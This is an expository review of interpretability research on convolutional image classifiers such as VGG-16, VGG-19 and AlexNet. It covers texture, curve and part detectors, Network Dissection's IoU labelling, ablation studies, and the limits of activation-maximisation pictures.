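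Yu and colleagues also measured the share of responses equal to zero, which generally rose with depth in both networks and was higher in VGG-16's late layers than in AlexNet's. They took this as a sign that VGG-16 is better at removing irrelevant information. However, a zero shows only that a unit didn't respond at some position, and the missing response could have concerned the object as easily as the background. The two networks' pictures aren't fully comparable either, because the path back from VGG-16's conv5_3 passes through four pooling layers and the path from AlexNet's conv5 passes through two.

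The pictures of single units are more relevant to primitives. At conv5_3, pictures of the units that responded most to patches of cars showed windows, wheels and part of a bonnet. At conv4_1, the patch maps showed that patches producing similar responses share a texture or a simple shape. Texture is therefore still prominent in VGG-16 after seven earlier convolutional layers, well past the point where the simplest version of the account places the shift to object parts.

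### Texture and shape units in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues made the most careful measurements of VGG's early layers. They worked with the VGG-19 trained on ImageNet and studied conv1_2 to conv3_4, where receptive fields range from 5 to 48 pixels. Ordinary activation maximisation was no use for their question, because it can return the same striped patch for a simple cell and for a complex one. They wanted the whole range of images that excite a unit, so they searched for six images at once by maximising

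L = Σ yᵢ + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that image under a separate model of natural images, which acts as the regulariser. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the set, measured by the responses of the preceding layer. Raising λ makes the images differ more. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of its maximum.

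The method maximises the smallest distance between images because the average distance can be misleading. For a phase-invariant unit, three images at 0° and three at 180° have a high average distance but leave every phase in between unexplored. Maximising the smallest distance instead spreads the images evenly around the cycle.

In conv3_1, where the receptive field is 24 pixels wide, the smallest distance could at least double for each of the 256 units while the response fell by no more than 10%. For some units the distance could increase a hundredfold. Units in a VGG-19 with the same architecture but random weights allowed much less variation, so training must have produced the difference.

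Two units illustrate the variation. One responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. Its response depended on the spacing and colour of the grid lines, but not on their position or orientation, or on the background colour. Cadena and colleagues call such units *texture detectors*. The other unit responded to a circular form in the lower half of its field. The form could vary in colour and size but had to stay in place. They call such units *shape detectors*, although the shape here is only an arc or circle within 24 pixels, far smaller than the outline of most photographed objects.

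They then measured both properties for all the units they studied.

- *Shift index*. They synthesised an image twice as wide as the receptive field so that every crop from it would excite the unit as much as possible. The index is the average response to the crops, divided by the average response to the six original images. It is high for texture detectors, because any crop of a texture will do.
- *Combination index*. They averaged the six images in pairs, which gives 15 blends, and divided the average response to the blends by the average response to the originals. Blending two shifted grids destroys the grid, so texture detectors score low. Shape detectors score high, because the blends still have the right form in the right place.

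Units with a high score on one index tended to have a low score on the other, especially in block 3. This wasn't inevitable, since a complex cell would score high on both. Most units fell between the two extremes, so "texture detector" and "shape detector" describe the ends of a scale. Later layers tended to have lower shift indices than earlier ones. Larger receptive fields may explain part of that decline, because a pattern has to be regular over a larger area to fill them.

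In VGG-19, textures don't occupy a stage of their own between edges and parts. Conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer, already contains texture detectors alongside units that depend on the position of a curve. The finding doesn't extend to all image classifiers. Cadena and colleagues found hardly any phase-invariant units in the corresponding layers of ResNet-50, which was trained on the same task and has similar accuracy. They suggest this could explain why texture synthesis works better with VGG.

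### Curves and changes in fineness

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes two further kinds of early unit in VGG-19. Curve detectors respond to an arc in one orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of the field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, as at the boundary between a sharp object and a blurred background. Nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors, which shows that the standard list of primitives was incomplete.

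For VGG-19, Olah and colleagues offer only pictures, shown next to pictures of similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and a ResNet. They call their evidence that the same features form across networks anecdotal. Their detailed tests were on InceptionV1 and are a useful standard for a thorough case.

*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for a curve detector. Activation maximisation should produce curves. The photographs that excite the unit most should contain curves, and artificial drawings of curves should excite it too. Rotating a curve should weaken the unit's response and strengthen that of the unit tuned to the next orientation. The weights from earlier layers should combine features in a way that detects curves, and later units that detect curved shapes, such as circles, should use the unit's output. Finally, setting the weights by hand according to this explanation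 should produce a unit that behaves similarly. The paper reports that InceptionV1's curve detectors meet all seven conditions, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes the hand-built version, whose responses approximate those of the trained detectors over a range of sizes and orientations.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used drawn curves to test which properties affect these units' responses. The tests confirmed that colour and brightness have little effect and that the units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Orientation has a large effect, and each unit responds to only part of the full circle of orientations. Some drawn curves produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, but imperceptible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

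*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces how that family of detectors arises in InceptionV1. Fifteen units in one layer are driven mainly by two groups of units in the layer before, one tuned to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side of its field and from the other group on the opposite side, so it responds to the contrast between fine and coarse patterns. Similar detectors appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet at 29% to 33% of the way through each network. The same relative depth in VGG-19 would be around conv3_1 or conv3_2, but that is an extrapolation from other architectures.

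### Where striped filters could appear in VGG

AlexNet's first layer contains filters that look like small patches of parallel stripes, and people often cite them as proof that image classifiers begin with edge detection. VGG's first filters are only 3 pixels wide, so they can hold at most three one-pixel stripes, such as a dark one between two light ones. If VGG has detectors like AlexNet's, they must be in later layers.

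A filter can be selective for orientation without having several stripes. The 3 × 3 vertical-edge filter gives its maximum output of 3 for a vertical edge, at most 2 for an edge at 45°, and 0 for a horizontal edge. Filters in conv1_1 can therefore be selective for orientation, but only loosely.

Stacking layers sharpens the preference for vertical over diagonal edges. If a conv1_2 unit adds up this filter's outputs at three positions in a vertical column, a vertical edge gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. A diagonal edge crosses the column at an angle and gives at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, or 56% of the vertical response. If a conv2_1 unit repeats the operation after pooling, the figures are 27 and 13, or 48%. These weights are hand-picked, not taken from VGG. Negative weights from diagonal-edge units would sharpen the preference further.

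Detecting a pattern of several broad stripes requires a larger receptive field. VGG-16's receptive fields reach the 11-pixel width of AlexNet's first filters only in block 2, so detectors of that size become possible there. An AlexNet first-layer filter computes a single weighted sum, but a block 2 unit in VGG comes after at least two rounds of ReLU and a pooling step, so it could already be partly insensitive to the phase of the stripes.

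This shows only where VGG could have such units. Yu and colleagues didn't measure orientation tuning, and the indices that Cadena and colleagues used don't isolate it. A direct test would present stripes of every orientation, phase and width to each unit, and measure how quickly its response falls as the stripes turn away from its preferred angle.

### Objections to the pictures

Most of this evidence relies on selected images. Zeiler and Fergus avoided one form of selection by picking units at random, but they showed only each unit's nine strongest responses from a validation set of 50,000 images. A unit could respond most strongly to dog faces and more weakly to a mixture of other things.

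Cammarata and colleagues examined this possibility for one InceptionV1 curve detector. They sampled photographs at every level of response, and Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Strong responses nearly always came from images with curves, but they were very rare, and many of the images with weak responses had no curve that he could see. When responses were weighted by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that he had missed, and further analysis revealed subtle curves in many of the images. The label "curve detector" seems fair for this unit, but the nine best patches would have made it look much more selective for curves than it is.

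Some units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A single synthesised image might show only one of these. Searching for several different images at once, as Cadena and colleagues did, makes the others more likely to appear.

A more basic objection is that knowing what excites a unit most says little about its response to anything else. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this for a wide range of functions, including neural networks. A case with two pixels, x and y, each between 0 and 1, illustrates the point. Compare these two units:

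f(x, y) = 0.1x − 0.9y + 0.9

g(x, y) = 0.9x − 0.1y + 0.1

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so activation maximisation gives identical pictures for them. Yet for the image (1, 1), f gives 0.1 and g gives 0.9. The proof concerns what the pictures can guarantee, and doesn't show that they usually mislead in trained networks. In conv1_1 the pictures are unnecessary, because each filter has only 27 weights, which can be read directly.

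Geirhos and colleagues also built networks that produced misleading pictures of their units. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that separates synthesised images from photographs and routes them differently. The units' pictures could then show anything, including the *Mona Lisa*, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Because few people would modify a network this way, they also looked at whether an unmodified InceptionV1 processes the two kinds of image differently. They synthesised an image for each class and compared the responses it produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, these responses differed about as much as responses to photographs of two different classes. They became more similar only in the last third.

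That is a serious problem for pictures of output units, but its implications for pictures of early units are less clear. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised cat could reasonably have different low-level features from a photographed cat and still capture what makes it a cat. They also didn't run the comparison on pictures of early units or on VGG. They advise using synthesised pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence, such as real images. By that standard, the comparison with random weights provides good support for the texture detectors in conv3_1, but they still need to be tested on photographs.

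Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether pictures help people predict what a unit will do. They used 767 units from nine networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 but not VGG. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it very little, then predicted which of two new photographs would excite it more. Random guesses would be correct 50% of the time.

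With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time. Synthesised pictures helped less in every network. However, the new photographs in this version were those that activated the unit most and least strongly in the whole of ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs with two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples they fell almost to chance. So people do learn something from the examples, but mainly about how a unit behaves at its extremes.

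Zimmermann and colleagues found that in most of the networks, a unit's depth had little relation to how well people could predict its responses from the pictures, even though early units have simpler patterns. The exceptions were two networks trained on 400 million captioned images, where later units were easier to predict than earlier ones. They left out the very first convolutional layers.

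## Object parts and whole objects in single units

The images a unit responds to most strongly can suggest that it detects wheels or dogs. To test this, researchers take photographs in which every wheel and dog has been outlined, and compare the outlines with the places where the unit responds. A computer can make this comparison for thousands of units.

### What would make a unit a detector

A *part detector* detects one kind of object part, such as wheels, and an *object detector* detects one kind of whole object, such as cars.

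Showing that a unit fits either definition requires two measurements. *Recall* is the share of all wheels that the unit responds to, and *precision* is the share of its responses that fall on wheels. A unit that responds to anything round has high recall for wheels but low precision, while a unit that responds only to spoked bicycle wheels has high precision but low recall. The response should also occur where the wheel is, because a unit that responds somewhere in most photographs of cars might be responding to the road.

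It is hard to tell a car detector from a wheel detector because most photographs of cars show wheels. A car detector should respond to a car whose wheels are hidden, but not to a wheel on its own.

A unit could pass all these tests and still not influence the network's output. Researchers test for influence by *ablation*, which means setting the unit's responses to zero and measuring what the network can no longer do.

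### How Network Dissection labels a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that automatically matches units to named concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied an updated, five-step version to VGG-16.

1. Run many photographs through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
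2. Find the level that only the top 1% of these responses exceed, counting all positions in all photographs.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above that level. This is the unit's active region.
4. Use a separate network, trained to label every pixel of a photograph, to mark the pixels that belong to each concept. The list has 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours.
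5. Measure the overlap between the active region and each concept, and label the unit with the best match. If even the best match scores below 4%, the unit doesn't count as a detector.

The measure of overlap is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in at least one of them

The overlap score is 100% when the two regions coincide and 0 when they share no pixels. Suppose the photographs contain 1,000 pixels in total, so the active region is the 1% with the strongest responses, or 10 pixels. Nine of those pixels lie on cars, and six of the nine lie on wheels.

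| Concept | Pixels it covers | Pixels shared with the unit | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 20 | 6 | 10 + 20 − 6 = 24 | 25.0% |
| Car | 100 | 9 | 10 + 100 − 9 = 101 | 8.9% |
| Road | 250 | 1 | 10 + 250 − 1 = 259 | 0.4% |

The unit's label would be "wheel", even though more of its active region lies on cars. IoU penalises a unit for leaving parts of a concept uncovered, and this unit leaves most of each car uncovered.

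The active region always covers 1% of all pixels, which also limits the possible IoU scores. A concept that covers 10% of all pixels can't score above 10%, because the active region is only a tenth of its size. A concept that covers 0.2% can't score above 20%, because at least four-fifths of the active region must lie outside it. A low IoU can therefore reflect how many pixels the concept covers as well as how well the unit detects it.

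### Objects and parts in block 5

The VGG-16 in this experiment was trained on Places365, unlike Simonyan and Zisserman's original, which was trained on ImageNet. Places365 has 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene classes, such as airfields and ski resorts. The images were 224 × 224 pixels, and their labels named the scene but none of the objects in it. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that matched at least one unit in a layer.

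| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 132 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Of the 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 matched the most object classes and conv5_1 matched the most parts. The researchers' script, *dissect_all.sh*, uses the same 1% threshold and 4% cut-off for every layer.

The rise from 28 to 51 object classes is good evidence that units for whole objects become more common with depth. Both layers have 512 units and 14 × 14 feature maps, so neither the number of units nor the resolution can explain the increase. The growth in receptive field size from 132 to 196 pixels may have helped, but it wouldn't create object detectors without suitable training.

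The evidence for a separate stage of parts is much weaker. The number of parts that units match falls by only three between conv5_1 and conv5_3, and units in conv5_1 already match more object classes than parts. The definition of a part is also unusually broad. To find units that specialise in one region of an object, Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of each of the 335 object classes to the list of parts. These halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. A unit that responds to the upper half of a large object could therefore count as a part detector even if people have no word for that part.

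*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of AlexNet, found no layer where more units detected object parts than whole objects. It used descriptions that people had written after looking at the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. Other people then judged whether each description was valid. The network had learned to classify scenes into the 205 classes of Places205. The table leaves out the smaller numbers of units for materials and whole scenes.

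| AlexNet layer | All units | Colour | Texture | Part | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| conv2 | 256 | 45 | 53 | 0 | 22 |
| conv3 | 384 | 44 | 64 | 13 | 109 |
| conv4 | 384 | 19 | 72 | 17 | 127 |
| conv5 | 256 | 12 | 23 | 16 | 114 |

Colour units become less common with depth and object units more common, as the usual account predicts. But part units appear in the same layer where object units become common, and part units remain a small minority. Some of the descriptions are probably overstated. For example, two conv1 units count as object units, although their receptive fields are only 11 pixels wide.

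### A unit for airplanes

Unit 150 in VGG-16's conv5_3 matches "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training photographs had no airplane labels, although five of the 365 scene classes, including "runway" and "hangar", relate to aviation.

Whether 9.0% is a good match depends on how common airplanes are. If they covered 0.2% of all pixels, for example, the highest possible IoU would be 20%. A unit with an IoU of 9.0% would then cover about half of all airplane pixels, but only a tenth of its active region would lie on airplanes.

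Bau and colleagues also tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They classified a photograph as an airplane whenever the unit's strongest response exceeded 23.4. This rule had a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane photographs that the rule accepted and the share of other photographs that it rejected.

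This is strong evidence that the response carries information about airplanes, even in photographs unlike those in training. It doesn't show that most strong responses come from airplanes. ImageNet's validation set has 100 photographs in the two airplane classes and 49,900 in the others. If the rule classified 85.6% of each group correctly, it would accept about 86 airplane photographs and about 7,200 others. Its accuracy could differ between the two groups, and a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more airplanes.

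### What the network loses without its units

Bau and colleagues then used ablation to find out which conv5_3 units the network relied on. For each scene class, they removed the units one at a time and measured how much worse the network became at telling that class from all the others. They used training images to rank the units, and separate images to test the effect of removing groups of them. They didn't retrain the network.

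For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts (%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, the network could hardly recognise them better than chance (50%). With only those 20, it did almost as well as before. On average across scene classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

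The last column helps explain an earlier disagreement about whether selective units matter. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs?* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues, which found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) argued in reply that such units matter for individual classes. The ski-resort result supports this argument. Removing the 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, so a test of overall accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

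These experiments show that the network depends on particular units, but they don't confirm the units' labels. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy, regardless of their labels. Removing the "snow" unit would still harm the recognition of ski resorts if the unit responded to any smooth white surface. The researchers did find a more direct link between importance and labels, in that units important to many classes tended to match a concept more closely than units important to only one class or none.

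Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for people to see, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less strongly to the altered photograph, while units for beds, sofas and people's heads responded more strongly in places where it contained no such things. These units evidently influence the classification, but the experiment raises doubts about their labels, since something other than a bed can activate a "bed" unit.

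The ablations show that the network uses objects to recognise scenes, but they also do not test the usual claim that it builds objects from parts. To show that, researchers would need to remove units for wheels, for example, and measure the effect on a unit for cars.

### A stricter test with annotated parts

*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) tested units against hand-drawn outlines of object parts. From the PASCAL-Part collection of photographs, the study selected 105 kinds of part, such as cat ears and car wheels, across 16 object classes. It tested the last layer of blocks 3, 4 and 5 in two versions of VGG-16, one trained only to classify ImageNet photographs and the other trained further on PASCAL photographs to find objects and draw boxes around them.

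They treated every local peak in a unit's feature map as a detection of the part. A detection counted as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 40% with the box around a real part. They then ranked the detections by response strength and calculated the *average precision*, which is 100 when the unit detects every example of the part and responds to each more strongly than to anything else.

The test conditions strongly favored the units. The researchers cropped each photograph to a single object, so the background caused few false alarms. They tested on the same photographs used for the object-detection training. For each pair of unit and part, they trained a small linear model to move and resize the unit's box, because a receptive field rarely fits a part closely. They also searched for the best group of units for each part, so the scores below are for groups rather than single units.

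| Network and training | Block 3 (AlexNet conv3) | Block 4 (conv4) | Block 5 (conv5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, Places scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

In both versions of VGG-16, the score rises with depth, and most of the rise comes between conv3_3 and conv4_3. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested that a deeper network can develop part units later, since VGG-16 has six more convolutional layers after conv3_3, while AlexNet has only two after conv3. Training on object detection mainly changed VGG-16's later layers, raising the score by 4 points at conv5_3 but by only half a point at conv3_3.

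The low scores are not percentages of parts found, and even a score of 10 may not mean that a layer detects parts. In AlexNet's first layer, the best single unit scored 73.0 for the bodies of bottles, although its receptive field, 11 pixels wide, is too small to detect them. A bottle's body fills most of a photograph cropped to the bottle, so a large box near the middle will usually be correct. The groups from that layer averaged 9.6 over all 105 parts. VGG-16's scores at conv3_3 are only about 3 points higher, which suggests that conv3_3 contains few part detectors, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

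These results are compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that the number of parts peaks at conv5_1. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues didn't test conv5_1, so they couldn't have found a peak there. They also measured how well groups of units find parts on average, while Bau and colleagues counted the parts that match at least one unit. A later layer could match slightly fewer parts than an earlier one but find those parts better.

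### Units that find parts without being exclusive to them

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report their more detailed results for the AlexNet trained for object detection. With the best group of conv5 units for each part, 34 of the 105 parts had an average precision above 30. When the researchers ignored false alarms and counted the parts for which a group could find more than half the examples, the number rose to 71. They concluded that many parts have units that respond to them, but that these units are weak detectors because they also respond to other things.

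They published no such count for VGG-16. Its average score in the last layer, 26.1, is close to AlexNet's 24.2, so the same conclusion probably applies, but they haven't shown it directly.

Scores varied widely between parts. In AlexNet's conv5 layer, the best single unit for each part scored 58.2 for people's heads and 57.1 for bicycle wheels, but only 2.1 for bicycle saddles. Large parts generally scored higher than small ones. For cats, the best unit for eyes was in conv3 and scored 10.8, while the best unit for heads was in conv5 and scored 53.9. This order is consistent with the network building heads from eyes, but the score for eyes is too low to be strong evidence, and the experiment didn't examine the connections between the units.

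The researchers also asked two trained annotators to look at the ten strongest responses of every conv5 unit within each object class. The annotators found that, for an average class, 7% of units responded consistently to a part, 3% to a kind of background, such as grass, and 10% to something else, most often a colour or texture. Most units didn't respond consistently to anything the annotators could name. One unit would look like a wheel detector to anyone who examined only photographs of cars, but it also responded to legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats.

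By this method, 59 of the 105 parts had a unit, compared with 34 by average precision. The annotators saw only ten strong responses at a time, so they couldn't see false alarms among the weaker ones. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this is why researchers who looked at small selections of pictures, including Zeiler and Fergus, gave the impression that part detectors were common.

Most units may have no obvious meaning, but those that contribute most to recognising an object are much more likely to respond to one of its parts. When the researchers removed units one at a time, only about nine of the 256 had a clear effect on a given object class, and 40% of these responded to a part. Removing all nine together reduced the average score for the correct class from 69.2 to 20.6, while removing all the others instead reduced it to 40.4.

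### What a 4% match is worth

The 4% cut-off in Network Dissection is very low compared with the 40% that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required for a single box. The two figures measure different things, since one pools all the pixels in a collection and the other compares two boxes. But precision and recall show how little a 4% match guarantees. For any two regions,

1 ÷ IoU = 1 ÷ precision + 1 ÷ recall − 1,

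where precision is the share of the active region that lies on the concept and recall is the share of the concept that the region covers. When IoU is 4%, the left side is 25. If precision and recall are equal, each must be 1/13, because 13 + 13 − 1 = 25. A unit can therefore count as a dog detector when 12 of every 13 pixels in its active region lie on something other than a dog.

Many of the accepted units have IoUs well above the cut-off, but few are close to 100%. MIT CSAIL, where researchers developed the method, shows selected units from scene classifiers on its project website. Their IoUs in conv5_3 include values from 5.8% to 20.5%.

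One reply is that an IoU of 4% is still far above chance. If the active region were unrelated to the concept, the expected IoU would be below 1%, however common the concept was. So a 4% match is evidence of a link, even if the unit is a poor detector.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues also replaced the 256 conv5 units of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of those units, chosen so that the layer kept all its information. The number of distinct concepts with a match fell by 80%. This suggests that the cut-off is meaningful, because otherwise the mixtures should have matched as many concepts as the original units. But the mixtures still matched about a fifth as many concepts, so some labels may be uninformative about the particular units that have them.

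Zhou, Bau and colleagues also reported that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This makes comparisons between networks more trustworthy than any single count. The count of 51 object classes matched by conv5_3, for example, would be smaller with a stricter cut-off.

### Seven bus units on new photographs

Gale and colleagues tested how reliable the labels are. They took the seven conv5_3 units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, and recorded their responses to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the photographs were of buses. The last column of the table gives the number of buses among the 100 photographs that each unit responded to most strongly.

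| IoU (%) | Average response to buses | Average response to other photographs | Buses in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53 |
| 15 | 131.9 | 16.1 | 45 |
| 8 | 101.7 | 17.5 | 24 |
| 7 | 75.5 | 12.5 | 19 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 9.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 8.1 | 12 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 5.9 | 8 |

On average, all seven units respond much more strongly to photographs of buses than to other photographs. Yet nearly half of the 100 photographs that activate the best unit most strongly show something else, and for the weakest unit, 92 of the top 100 do. Both can be true because photographs without buses are far more numerous. Even if only a few in a thousand produce a strong response, they can outnumber the photographs of buses.

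Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of choice. As a moderate standard, they suggest that a unit should, at some threshold, respond to more than half of the objects, and that those objects should outnumber the false alarms. The best bus unit probably fails this standard. It would have to respond to more than 150 of the 300 buses, and to fewer other images than buses, but only 53 of its top 100 images are buses, and precision usually falls as the threshold is lowered.

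There are two reasons not to judge the units too harshly. Buses make up only 0.3% of the photographs, so even 8 in the top 100 is about 27 times the number expected by chance. ImageNet also has classes for similar vehicles, such as streetcars and minivans. Gale and colleagues count a strong response to a streetcar as a false alarm, just like a strong response to a teapot, although it is a milder mistake.

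The IoU scores are still useful for ranking units. The two units with the highest IoU have the most buses in their top 100, and the number falls steadily as IoU decreases. The cut-off works less well because it gives the same label to units of very different quality.

A high score on a unit's strongest responses can be just as misleading. Gale and colleagues describe a unit in fc6 of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. Of the 60 photographs it responded to most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies, so these photographs alone would make it look like an almost perfect butterfly detector. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs that the network classified correctly, and 72 of the others produced no response in the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues' tests with example images showed the same general problem in other networks.

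### The list of concepts and the quality of the outlines

Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list, so if a unit responds to something else, the method either rejects the unit or labels it as something similar. In one of Zhou, Bau and colleagues' examples from AlexNet, a person described a unit's patches as horizontal lines, while the method labelled the unit "crosswalk". They also describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. On scene photographs, where white ellipsoids are rare, such a unit could easily be mistaken for an airplane detector.

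To check the labels, the researchers showed people 15 patches for each AlexNet unit and asked whether a label described most of them. They used only units that people had already managed to describe. For conv5, people accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. For conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%. Within conv5, people accepted 75% of object labels, 75% of part labels and 39% of texture labels. These results support using the method for late layers, although the patches again came from each unit's strongest responses.

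The outlines are another source of error. In the 2017 work, people marked the concepts in the test photographs, but Bau and colleagues later used a segmentation network for this. Its average IoU was only 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. Some of a unit's apparent mistakes may therefore be the segmentation network's, and the unit may match the concept better than its score indicates. The errors can also raise a unit's score, for example if both networks mistake the same white shape for an airplane.

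The main pattern doesn't seem to depend on the segmentation network, because Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found more object detectors in the higher layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365 when they used the human outlines. The exact counts for conv5_1 and conv5_3 are less certain, especially for parts, where the two layers differ only slightly.

### How scene training affects the result

The best counts come from a scene classifier, but most people who use VGG-16 use the version trained on ImageNet. A scene classifier can use whole objects as evidence, such as a stove and a sink for the label "kitchen", whereas an ImageNet label names the object itself, so the useful evidence is the object's parts. Scene training should therefore produce more object units, and object training more part units.

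Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of several architectures, including VGG-16, and found that units matched more distinct concepts after training on Places than after training on ImageNet. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found the opposite for parts in AlexNet, which scored 18.1 after scene training and 23.2 after ImageNet training. The ImageNet version of VGG-16 may therefore have fewer object detectors in conv5_3 than the 51 object classes suggest, and relatively more part detectors. Yu and colleagues' pictures of windows, wheels and part of a bonnet at conv5_3 are consistent with this.

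Zhou, Bau and colleagues also followed the units of an AlexNet while they retrained it from ImageNet to Places365. Of its 256 conv5 units, 139 kept the same label and 117 changed. Among those that changed, the old and new concepts most often had a similar shape (47 units), texture (31) or colour (18). Only 13 units changed to a similar kind of object. One unit that had detected white dogs later matched waterfalls.

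These changes suggest that many units respond to a visual pattern, and that their labels depend partly on which objects in the training photographs have that pattern. The waterfall unit might still respond to white dogs. Network Dissection would be unlikely to reveal this with scene photographs that contained few dogs, but photographs of dogs and waterfalls in different colours could reveal it.

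## Concepts spread over many units and the links between layers

Most units in block 5 are poor detectors of anything people can name, but the layer could still represent such concepts across many units. For example, it could represent dogs by a pattern of responses across units that are not themselves dog detectors.

### A concept as a direction

Suppose that unit A responds to long fur and unit B to black noses. The table gives invented responses to six photographs.

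| Photograph | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dog, face half hidden | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Medium-haired dog | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Short-haired dog, close-up of the face | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Fur rug | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Black button | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Neither unit detects dogs on its own, because the rug activates A more than two of the three dogs do, and the button does the same to B. But their activations sum to 6 for every dog and 4 for everything else, so a threshold of 5 on the sum separates the dogs from the rest.

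A graph that plots each photograph as a point, with A's response on one axis and B's on the other, is a small *activation space*. The space for conv5_3 has 512 axes, one for each unit. In the two-unit space, the weights (1, 1) define a *direction*, and the weighted sum measures how far a point lies along it. A single unit also defines a direction, since A alone has the weights (1, 0). Asking whether concepts belong to single units therefore means asking which directions represent them.

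### Learned combinations of units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared single units with learned combinations of units. They argued that a network usually needs far more concepts than a layer has units, so at least some concepts must share units. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the annotated photographs from Network Dissection.

In the segmentation task, they marked the positions where each unit's response was in its top 0.5%. For each of 682 concepts, they found the single unit whose marks best matched the outlines. They then learned a weight for every unit in the layer, added up the weights of the units marked at each position, and labelled the position as part of the concept if the total was high enough. They scored the results by IoU on new photographs. In the classification task, they averaged each unit's responses over the photograph and learned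 weights to predict whether each of 1,189 concepts appeared in it.

The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation (%) | Classification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6 | 87.8 |
| conv2 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| conv3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| conv4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| conv5 | 75.7 | 88.1 |

Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the segmentation failures to concepts with few training examples or to very small objects, which are hard to outline on the coarse maps of later layers. The falling segmentation figures therefore may not mean that concepts move into single units with depth. The classification figures do not fall in this way. Average performance on both tasks generally improved with depth, except for colours.

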